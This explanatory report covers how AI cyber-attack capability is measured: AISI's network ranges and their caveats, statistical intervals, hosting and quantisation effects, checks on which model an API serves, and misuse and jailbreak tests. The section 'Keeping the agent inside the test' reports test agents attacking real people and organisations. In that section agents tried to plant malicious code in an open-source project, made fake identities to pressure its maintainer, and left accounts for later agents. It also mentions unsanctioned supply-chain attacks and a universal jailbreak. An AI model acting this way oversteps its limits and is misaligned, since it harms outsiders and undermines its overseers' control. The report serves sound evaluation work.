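Some ranges have no defences. Others have software that blocks suspicious programs, or even people who watch for alarms and shut the intruder out. The evaluator also limits how many tokens the agent can use, and this limit has to be much higher than for a single task. AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt on its best-known range, forty times its usual limit for narrow cyber tasks. After each attempt, the evaluator restores every machine to its original state, so that nothing one agent leaves behind can help the next.

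### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of four subnets and about 20 hosts. The agent starts with access to the network, and the attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version completed 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 completed 3.

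By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 on it, one of the few tests that the model's hosting allowed. Kimi K3 completed 1 run in 10. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

The average doesn't show how much the runs varied. Kimi K3's one complete run contributed 32 steps, so its other nine must have stopped at about step 15 on average, close to Opus 4.6's average of 16. By the same calculation, Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs in April averaged about 18 steps, so its lead over Opus 4.6 came largely from the three runs it completed. The steps also differ in difficulty, so an agent at step 16 has not necessarily done half the work.

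Each step depends on the ones before it, so a model that gets stuck early is never tested on the later steps. In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, another AISI range, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI noted that the failure did not prove the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment. The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

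The Last Ones is an easy target in other ways. It contains a deliberately built attack path, has no active defenders or defensive software, and does not penalise an agent for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

### How much ten runs can show

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the same model could easily do better or worse in the next ten. An exact binomial interval accounts for this by giving the range of underlying success probabilities *p* that would not make the observed result too surprising. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the *p* at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the *p* at which a result at least as bad has a probability of 2.5%.

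For Kimi K3's single success in 10 runs, the lower end satisfies

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025

which gives *p* = 0.3%. The upper end satisfies

(1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 = 0.025

where the two terms are the probabilities of no success and of exactly one. This gives *p* = 45%. Kimi K3 might therefore complete The Last Ones almost never, or nearly half the time.

If every run succeeds, the upper end of the interval is 100% and only the lower end, *p*, needs calculating. For 12 successes in 12 runs, *p*^12 = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/12), or 74%. The table gives the intervals for The Last Ones and for AISI's newer range, Zero Energy.

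| Range | Model | Complete runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

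Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 complete runs is weak evidence that the later version is better. If two equally capable models finished nine of 20 runs between them, chance alone would divide the successes 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. Kimi K3's gap to the model that finished 7 of 10 is much harder to explain by chance, since an equally uneven split would occur about 2% of the time. The step averages point the same way, and they include progress in failed runs, which is not reflected in the count of complete runs.

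More attempts narrow the interval, but they cost money. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable. The interval describes only chance variation between attempts on the same twenty or so machines, so more attempts cannot show how a model would do on a different network. It is also valid only if the attempts are independent, which depends on the evaluator resetting everything an agent can change.

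### Zero Energy

Once models were regularly finishing The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its design. The network runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows computers. It has three forests, one each for the corporate, management and research networks. A forest is a self-contained Active Directory installation with its own administrators, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically control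 the others. The company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, reserves a workstation for administrators, and runs endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

The agent starts on a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. The agent can connect to the network but has no username or password for it. Its objective is to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on a Windows network an intruder can often use it to log in without knowing the password. AISI gave the models this objective but no hints.

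A failed attack is harder to interpret when the range has no planted route. An agent that fails on The Last Ones has missed a route that the range's builders know exists. On Zero Energy, nobody knew beforehand whether success was possible. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* cites a summary saying that the NCSC's review had found no complete route to the objective. A failure would therefore have been hard to interpret, but a success means that the agent found a route for itself.

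GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. Even if that run counts as a failure, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's success rate starts at 62%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
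| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Ten further runs would cost about $1,700, which is far less than five months of expert work, so evaluators can afford more attempts much more easily than a second network of this quality.

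The successful agents formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This required knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

The difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for chance, almost regardless of how many attempts GPT-5.6 Sol made. If it had made only three attempts and were as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, the probability that it would account for all three failures among the 15 runs would be 1 in 455. Its success rate is less certain. Three failures in three attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 71%, and 12 failures in 12 attempts with one of up to 26%.

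The same generations of models had scored almost equally on short tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network-attack challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. Irregular and AISI used different targets and set-ups, which may explain some of the contrast. Even so, the six-point difference on short challenges was little indication that one model would solve Zero Energy every time and the other never would.

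### What AISI's caveats do to the result

The router fault most affects how to interpret the result. Zero Energy was designed to require an agent to compromise the company's external machines before it could reach the protected internal ones. A mistake in the router's configuration let an agent forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. It could then reach internal services and domain controllers, the servers that check logins, directly from its starting machine, though it still had no credentials. Diario TI reports that AISI's review had missed the mistake.

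The 12 successes are therefore evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do once it can reach a company's internal systems, but much weaker evidence that it could have broken in from outside. AISI describes the starting position as assumed compromise, in a statement quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

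The fault also makes the comparison between models unfair if GPT-5.6 Sol did not have the same opening, because it then faced a harder task. It probably did have the opening, since the fault was in the range's router rather than in any model's settings, and AISI's statement refers to "the models" without excluding one. However, Mathur mentions the extra access only for the two Astra models, and no published account confirms that all three ran on the same configuration. If they did, the comparison is still fair, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed with the same advantage. Part of the difference could then be that the Astra models noticed the opening and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not, which would itself be a difference in skill.

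AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. A criminal with an ordinary account would first have to get past those safeguards, so the criminal's success rate could be far below 12 in 12.

Endpoint protection ran automatically, so the agents faced some resistance, but no security team watched the alarms or shut off compromised accounts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra's almost 43, which would give an alert team plenty of time to react. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, with average success rates of 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore shrink against a security team, though the Zero Energy results cannot show by how much.

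Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets from the rest of a computer's memory, was off because the range's computers were virtual machines and the feature did not work well inside them. Had it been on, it might have blocked an attack route that relied on stealing secrets from memory, but it would not have affected a route through a flaw in a network service.

The machines also had no security updates from September 2026 or later, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A company that installs updates promptly would have fixed some of the flaws that were open on the range. This condition is realistic for many companies, though, because they take longer than two months to install updates.

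The effect of the network's size and tidiness is harder to judge. Zero Energy is small and has no real users, forgotten old systems or cloud services. Real companies have more machines to search, and their cloud security tools might catch an intruder, but they also have staff who can be tricked and old servers that nobody has updated for years. The objective was also narrow, since an agent could stop once it had the hash and did not have to find valuable data or remove it unnoticed.

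These conditions help to reconcile the Zero Energy results with Irregular's apparently opposite finding that GPT-6 Astra's capabilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". A network can be hardened compared with The Last Ones and still lack defences that another evaluator would include, so a report that calls a network hardened should list its controls. AISI regards its results as a minimum, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper could improve them. Success rates are already at 100%, so any improvement would appear as faster and cheaper runs, or as success on a harder range.

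### An open range from Fudan University

Outside researchers cannot rerun AISI's tests, because its ranges are private. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, offers a public alternative. Anyone can download the simulated networks and the software that starts and resets them, connects an agent and checks the results.

AgentCyberRange measures two stages of an attack separately. The web stage contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and the agent has to discover and exploit them from outside without seeing the source code. Some are public, some are previously undisclosed, and Liu and colleagues planted others. In the second stage, the agent already has an entry point and tries to take over more of the network. This stage uses eight ranges with 156 internal hosts, many of which have no flaws, as in a real company. Some ranges also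 contain antivirus software or honeypots, decoy machines that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them.

The evaluator can choose among three levels of help. In the second stage, the lowest level gives the agent only the address of the entry point. The middle level adds a map of the network, and the highest adds specific vulnerabilities and hints. Comparing the agent's results across levels helps show whether it fails because it cannot find a weakness or because it cannot exploit one.

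GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, did best of the six systems that Liu and colleagues tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks in the second stage. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%, but still failed at most tasks. The hints doubled its success rate on the web tasks, which suggests that finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty, at least there. The tested systems missed hidden parts of applications, lost track of long chains of steps, and touched honeypots. Some altered their attack code to get past defences on individual machines.

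GPT-5.5's 31.7% is close to its 3 complete runs out of 10 on The Last Ones, but the first figure covers separate tasks across eight networks, while the second counts complete attacks on one. The eight networks are AgentCyberRange's main strength, since a model that does well on all of them is probably not just suited to one designer's habits. Because the range is open, outsiders can look for mistakes such as Zero Energy's router fault, but the published solutions also increase the risk of contamination. A private range keeps its solutions secret for longer, but readers have to trust the people who built it.

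### Keeping the agent inside the test

In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

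AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created false identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

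AISI had left internet access open and had not told the agents to keep away from outside parties, so they did not have to break out of their environment, unlike the OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face the same month. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to the agent within the permitted scope. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, since other agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

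Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) contained such actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. An exact binomial confidence interval for these rates would be misleading because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the machines in AISI's range between attempts could not remove what agents had left on the internet. Open internet access can therefore make a capability test's statistics unreliable as well as endanger outsiders.

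AISI stopped all related evaluations, disabled internal access to its most capable models, and ended every run within an hour of the alarm. It then began adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Evaluators now have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes to its test environment and the work that remained. All the Zero Energy evaluations ran with the internet off. AISI separately monitored the agents to keep them within the limits of the test, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a report by the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro.

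AISI also plans to check that every task can be solved by the intended route, since near-impossible tasks seem to push agents towards forbidden routes. Zero Energy has no intended route, so nobody could make this check before a model solved it. The lack of an intended route makes success on the range more informative, but it also makes strict containment more important. AISI had a further reason to be cautious with these models, because in September it had found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a victim through software it gets from someone else) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

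Cutting off the internet makes a range less realistic. A human attacker can download a specialised tool, look up a manual, read about a newly published flaw or rent a server elsewhere. An offline agent has only the tools on its starting machine and what it learned in training, so it may spend hours rebuilding a program that an attacker could download in seconds. Offline results therefore probably understate what a model could do with internet access, and may overstate how long it would take. Evaluators can restore some realism by storing copies of common tools and manuals inside the range. Most organisations now rely on cloud login services, which are harder to copy because they run on their vendors' servers.

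## Choosing where the model runs during a capability test

An evaluator can cut a cyber range off from the internet, but the model attacking it often runs on another organisation's servers. If a filter there blocks an exploit, or the service drops the start of a long conversation, the score falls just as it would if the model lacked skill. A capability score therefore depends on the service that runs the model, but it doesn't measure whether an intruder could break into that service.

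Evaluators can run downloaded weights themselves, use the developer's API, or buy access from a third-party host, a company that runs other developers' models.

| | Evaluator's own servers | Developer's API | Third-party host |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator controls** | Weights, number precision, settings, filters and updates | Prompts, scaffold, budget and the settings that the API offers | The same as with the developer's API, plus the choice of host |
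| **The evaluator must trust** | Its own configuration, and the cloud company if it rents machines | The developer to serve the named model unchanged and keep test items private | The host to do the same with a model it did not make |
| **Main distortions** | Configuration mistakes, reduced precision | Filters, rate limits, silent model changes, leaked test items | Reduced precision, short context limits, rerouted requests, leaked test items |

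### How a service can change the score

A service can save memory by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantisation. A 16-bit format, FP16, stores the number 0.3 as about 0.30005. The most common 8-bit format, FP8, stores it as 0.3125 but takes half the space. Many of the rounding errors cancel out over billions of multiplications, so a well-made 8-bit version usually scores almost as well as the original. Some hosts use only four bits, which makes a loss of skill harder to avoid.

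The context limit is the longest conversation the model can read at once. An agent on a range may find a password in its tenth message and need it in its two-hundredth. If the host sets a low context limit, the scaffold has to drop or summarise the early messages and may lose the password. A limit on the length of replies can cut off an exploit partway through. Some services also withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, so the scaffold cannot send it back at the next step.

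Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send per minute, matter mainly in tests that limit time instead of tokens or turns. Third-party hosts can also reroute requests when they are busy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison of seven models by the Israeli firm A Security. In the firm's early runs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through one provider, many requests went to a substitute. The firm then tied the model to a single provider, and the model found 93% of the planted vulnerabilities, the best result in the test.

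A developer may replace the model behind an API without changing its name, so a test that takes a month can measure two different models. According to AISI, one benefit of open-weight models is that providers cannot change or withdraw them. An evaluator who has to use an API can run the same few tasks at the start and end of the test to look for signs that the model has changed.

Once an evaluator sends secret test items to a hosted service, the service's logs contain the tasks and, if the agent succeeds, the solutions, and a developer could train its next model on both. Running the weights privately prevents this, but neither that nor cutting off internet access removes what the model has already memorized. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3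 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.

### CAISI's set-up for GLM-5.2

CAISI ran its downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with three types of Nvidia data-centre chip. It chose the FP8 version over the FP16 one because Z.ai seemed to serve FP8 to its users, judging by a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for context length, maximum reply length, output randomness and system prompt. It set the model to reason as long as possible and kept the reasoning in the conversation.

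A mistake in any of these settings could have made GLM-5.2 look weaker than it was. To rule this out, and to check that FP8 had reduced performance only slightly, CAISI reproduced the scores that Z.ai had published on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. A serious error, such as the wrong conversation format, would almost certainly have lowered these scores too.

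The check is less sensitive to small faults. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score has a standard error of 2 points, too large to detect a loss of one or two points. Suppose a fault spoils one response in 200. The model would get about one more GPQA-Diamond question wrong, but an agent that sends 300 messages would receive at least one spoiled response in 78% of its attempts (1 − 0.995^300). Agents can recover from many such errors, but a long cyber task with a known score would still be a better check. Z.ai had published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, so CAISI had no such score to reproduce. Long software tasks are also hard to match between evaluators. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the system prompt, scaffold and token budget differ.

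A short prompt can affect a model's score more than the precision of its weights does. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a statement of confidence. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower.

CAISI did not use Z.ai's API or any other host, so it warned that results from those services might differ, especially in tests of security and safeguards. A host's filters affect which requests are refused much more than they affect the model's knowledge. CAISI's setup is therefore suited to measuring what a criminal could do with the downloaded model. A company that wants to buy access from Z.ai would need tests of Z.ai's service.

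CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud-based APIs. The capability tests ran without system-level safeguards, while the hijacking and refusal tests ran with them, as for the general public. GLM-5.2 ran without added filters in every test, as it would on a user's own machine. The comparison slightly favours the American models, because the people who served them knew them well, while CAISI had only about three weeks between GLM-5.2's release and its report to set up an unfamiliar model, and set-up mistakes usually lower scores. However, CAISI's set-up reproduced Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.2, so it is unlikely to explain much of the gap on ExploitBench, the benchmark of browser exploits, where GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high.

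### Giving evaluators access to closed models

An evaluator who tests a closed model without its filters needs a special account. Anyone who stole that account's key would get an attack tool that ordinary customers cannot use. Developers therefore have a security reason to restrict access, but if they restrict it too much, the evaluator cannot find out what the model can do.

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and sees only the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations, and white-box access includes the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development documents. Black-box access is enough for most capability tests, as long as the developer switches off the filters, but only an evaluator with the weights can be sure which model is running.

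Hurel and colleagues consider each kind of access, from sending requests to using the developer's computing infrastructure, and rate the severity of risks such as theft, accidental exposure and access that continues after it should have ended. They then assign countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both, following established principles such as granting only the permissions the work requires and setting an end date. For example, a developer might issue a key that works for one model, only from the evaluator's network, and expires when the test ends. The severity ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google, so they are informed judgements and not measurements of how often accounts with such access are stolen.

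### Kimi K3 before and after the release of its weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights only on 27 July, so outside developers could not yet run the model themselves (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights. They wrote that the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" allowed them to run only a selective set of cyber tests, but they did not describe the setup or explain how it limited them. They may have run the model through Moonshot's API or somewhere else. They may have left tests out because they did not want to show secret tasks to an outside host, but rate limits or missing settings could also have been the reason.

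As a result, their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability rests on ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone. A rough calculation with item response theory indicates how much this widened the confidence interval. A task that a model solves with probability *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*) of information about its ability, and the standard error is

SE = 1 / √(Σ *p*(1 − *p*))

Suppose each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks were simply passed or failed, and Kimi K3 had a 32% chance of passing each one, matching its actual score. The sum would be 41 × 0.32 × 0.68 = 8.9 and the standard error 0.33, or 58 points on CAISI's scale, so the 95% interval would extend about 114 points either way. If the institutes had added the 285 puzzles of CTF-Archive and the model had solved 39% of them, as GLM-5.2 did, the sum would rise to 76.7 and the interval would shrink to 39 points either way. The true figures differ because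 ExploitBench gives partial credit and its tasks vary in difficulty, but it is a reasonable guess that leaving out CTF-Archive made the interval about three times as wide.

Even the wider interval makes no allowance for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better at puzzles or web attacks than at browser exploits.

Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. Running them is expensive. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need at least 20 chips. AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, but the 12 August update to the joint assessment still relied on the selective tests.

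Irregular tested a copy of Kimi K3 that ran outside Moonshot's service. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the self-hosted model was the first open-weight model with a verified solution on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the scenarios. Kimi K3 produced no verified solution on FrontierCyber, which tests original vulnerability research on real targets. Both results agree with the institutes' finding that Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 and behind the best closed models, but they cannot narrow the institutes' interval because Irregular used different tasks and did not report success rates, numerical precision or token budgets.

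Z.ai also restricted early access to GLM-5.3, giving it only to selected security partners when it announced the model in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The first published scores were Z.ai's own. CAISI's assessment followed on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. An open-weight model can therefore attract weeks of attention before independent evaluators can choose how to run it.

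### Whether the set-up underestimates open-weight models

AISI writes that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do because it did not tune the set-up to them, but it doesn't estimate the shortfall. Work on other models suggests the shortfall could be more than slight. Kang and colleagues nearly doubled MiMo-V2.6-Pro's average on ExploitBench by changing the scaffold. AISI also did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models, and it does not say where they ran.

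Critics of the Kimi K3 result object to the token budget, arguing that the model writes at length and probably reached the 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, before it ran out of approaches to try. The limit allows less new text than it appears to if it counts the earlier conversation again each time the scaffold resends it. It probably does, because by AISI's figures a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. Anthropic charged $5 per million for new input, so most of the tokens must have been repeated text billed at a discount.

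If every turn adds *m* tokens and the scaffold never shortens the conversation, *n* turns use about *mn*²/2 tokens in total. A budget *B* then allows

*n* = √(2*B*/*m*)

turns. With 100 million tokens and 2,000 new tokens per turn, the agent gets about 316 turns. A model that writes twice as much per turn gets 224.

The evidence for a large effect is mixed. AISI found that GLM-5.2 needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7 of The Last Ones, and that it kept pace with Opus 4.6 before stalling at step 11, so wordiness probably wasn't its main problem. On the narrow cyber tasks, AISI also tried a limit of 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. But neither result covers Kimi K3. A larger budget would probably help the closed models too, since Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached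 the limit. The best way to settle the objection would be to rerun Kimi K3 and a closed model with several budgets and compare how fast each improves.

### Checking which model an API serves

An evaluator who cannot run a long test privately may still be able to check whether a host is serving the expected model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The evaluator collects several answers to each prompt in a set from a trusted copy of the weights, and the same number from the API. If the API serves the same model with the same settings, the two sets should differ only by chance.

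To compare the sets, the researchers use the maximum mean discrepancy, which is based on a measure of similarity *k* between two texts. A simple choice is the number of positions at which the texts agree. If *X* and *X′* are answers from the trusted copy, and *Y* and *Y′* are answers from the API, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = E[*k*(*X*, *X′*)] + E[*k*(*Y*, *Y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*X*, *Y*)]

where E stands for the average. If the API's answers resemble the trusted ones as much as each set resembles itself, the result is zero. For example, suppose a prompt allows only the answers "yes" and "no", and *k* is 1 for equal answers and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy answers "yes" 70% of the time and the API 50%. Two trusted answers then agree 58% of the time, two API answers 50%, and one of each 50%, so MMD² = 0.58 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.08.

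A small sample will sometimes show a discrepancy above zero even if the models are identical. The evaluator can therefore pool the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the discrepancy, perhaps a thousand times. If the real split gives a larger discrepancy than 95% of the random ones, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered models with a median power of 77.4%, so it typically missed a real change in slightly less than a quarter of attempts. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven answered differently from Meta's published weights. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, one or two false alarms would be normal among 31 faithful services, so most of the eleven differences were probably real. The services were not necessarily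 dishonest, since lower numerical precision or a different setting is enough to cause a difference. The test does not measure how much a cyber score would change.

A host can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Substituting a share *q* of requests multiplies MMD² by *q*². At 10%, the 0.08 in the example becomes 0.0008, and the evaluator needs roughly a hundred times as many samples. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) likewise found that tests based only on text struggle to detect subtle or deliberately disguised substitutions. The model's token probabilities are stronger evidence, but many APIs do not reveal them. Another option is hardware that certifies which software and weights it is running.

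These tests are most useful for open-weight models too large for the evaluator to run through a whole cyber range. Generating a few hundred short answers from a trusted copy costs far less than running ten attempts at 100 million tokens each. For a closed model, the evaluator has no trusted copy and can only compare the API's answers with its earlier ones. For a model like Kimi K3, an evaluator could save answers from the service at launch and compare them with answers generated from the weights once those are released.

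### What a report must state

Readers need the following details to judge whether a score reflects the model or how someone ran it. The two government assessments from July 2026 differ greatly in how many of these details they include.

| Detail | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the model | Weights from Hugging Face | Model released on 16 July |
| Where it ran | CAISI's own cloud servers | Not described |
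| Number precision | FP8 | Not stated |
| Chips and serving software | Chips named, software not | Not stated |
| Context, reply length, randomness, reasoning | Developer's recommendations | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Refusal training active, no added filters | Did not prevent the attacks, otherwise not described |
| Scaffold and budget | Both stated | 100 million tokens on The Last Ones |
| Check of the configuration | Two published scores reproduced | None reported |

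When evaluators test a model through an API, they should also report its exact version name, the dates of the runs, and whether the host could keep the test items. They should count attempts that ended in a refusal, a filter's block or a server error separately from those in which the model tried and failed. If 20 of 100 attempts never reached the model and it succeeded in 40 of the others, its success rate is 40% of all attempts but 50% of those that reached it.

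## Testing whether the deployed system refuses misuse and resists hijacking

Misuse tests measure refusals, which evaluators try to keep out of capability scores. Misuse and hijacking tests both examine the deployed system, so the provider's safeguards have to be on and set as they are for the public.

### Testing the version that customers use

A provider may apply different safeguards to different customers. In its September 2026 account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, OpenAI says the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk. An evaluator who sends hundreds of malicious requests from one account might therefore test stricter rules than a new customer would face. Using an account with special permissions for security work could instead mean testing looser rules. A report on a misuse test should therefore state what kind of account the evaluator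 used.

The evaluator also needs the configuration that the provider will release. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop their universal jailbreak, which worked on every test request. The system card also states that AISI could not verify the final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem. Other outside experts also attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak confirmed in those tests. This is evidence that OpenAI fixed known problems, but another search might have found new ones.

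Providers keep changing their safeguards after release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It planned to continue the search during deployment and to reproduce, fix and retest any reported jailbreaks. A misuse test result can therefore become outdated even if the model's weights and capability score stay the same.

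### Thirty malicious requests

CAISI's misuse test contains 30 single-message requests for attack ideas, exploits and other malicious code, sabotage, and ways around common defences. For the jailbroken version, CAISI uses whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on each model, because a criminal could also try several and keep the best.

A grading model checks whether each answer fully complies with the request. CAISI separately measures how much useful detail the answer contains, using a list of relevant keywords for each request. An answer containing five of 20 keywords would score 25%. This second measure is needed because a jailbroken model may comply with a request but produce an answer too vague to use. However, counting keywords does not test whether the advice is correct or the code runs.

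CAISI found that GLM-5.2 complied with only a small percentage of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in its answers, so a criminal would often have learned less by using it.

Chinese open-weight models had done much worse a year earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The requests and jailbreaks may have differed from those of 2026, so the exact size of the improvement from R1-0528 to GLM-5.2 is uncertain.

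Thirty requests are enough to detect a gap as large as 94% versus 8%, but not a small one. If a model complied with three of 30, its measured rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 27%, so a model that complied with five could easily be just as safe.

People who wanted to misuse GLM-5.2 seem to have had a different experience from CAISI's. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. These discussions are weak evidence, since nobody graded the answers the hackers got. But they are compatible with CAISI's result, because hackers can use jailbreaks outside CAISI's set of 30 and have no reason to state a malicious purpose.

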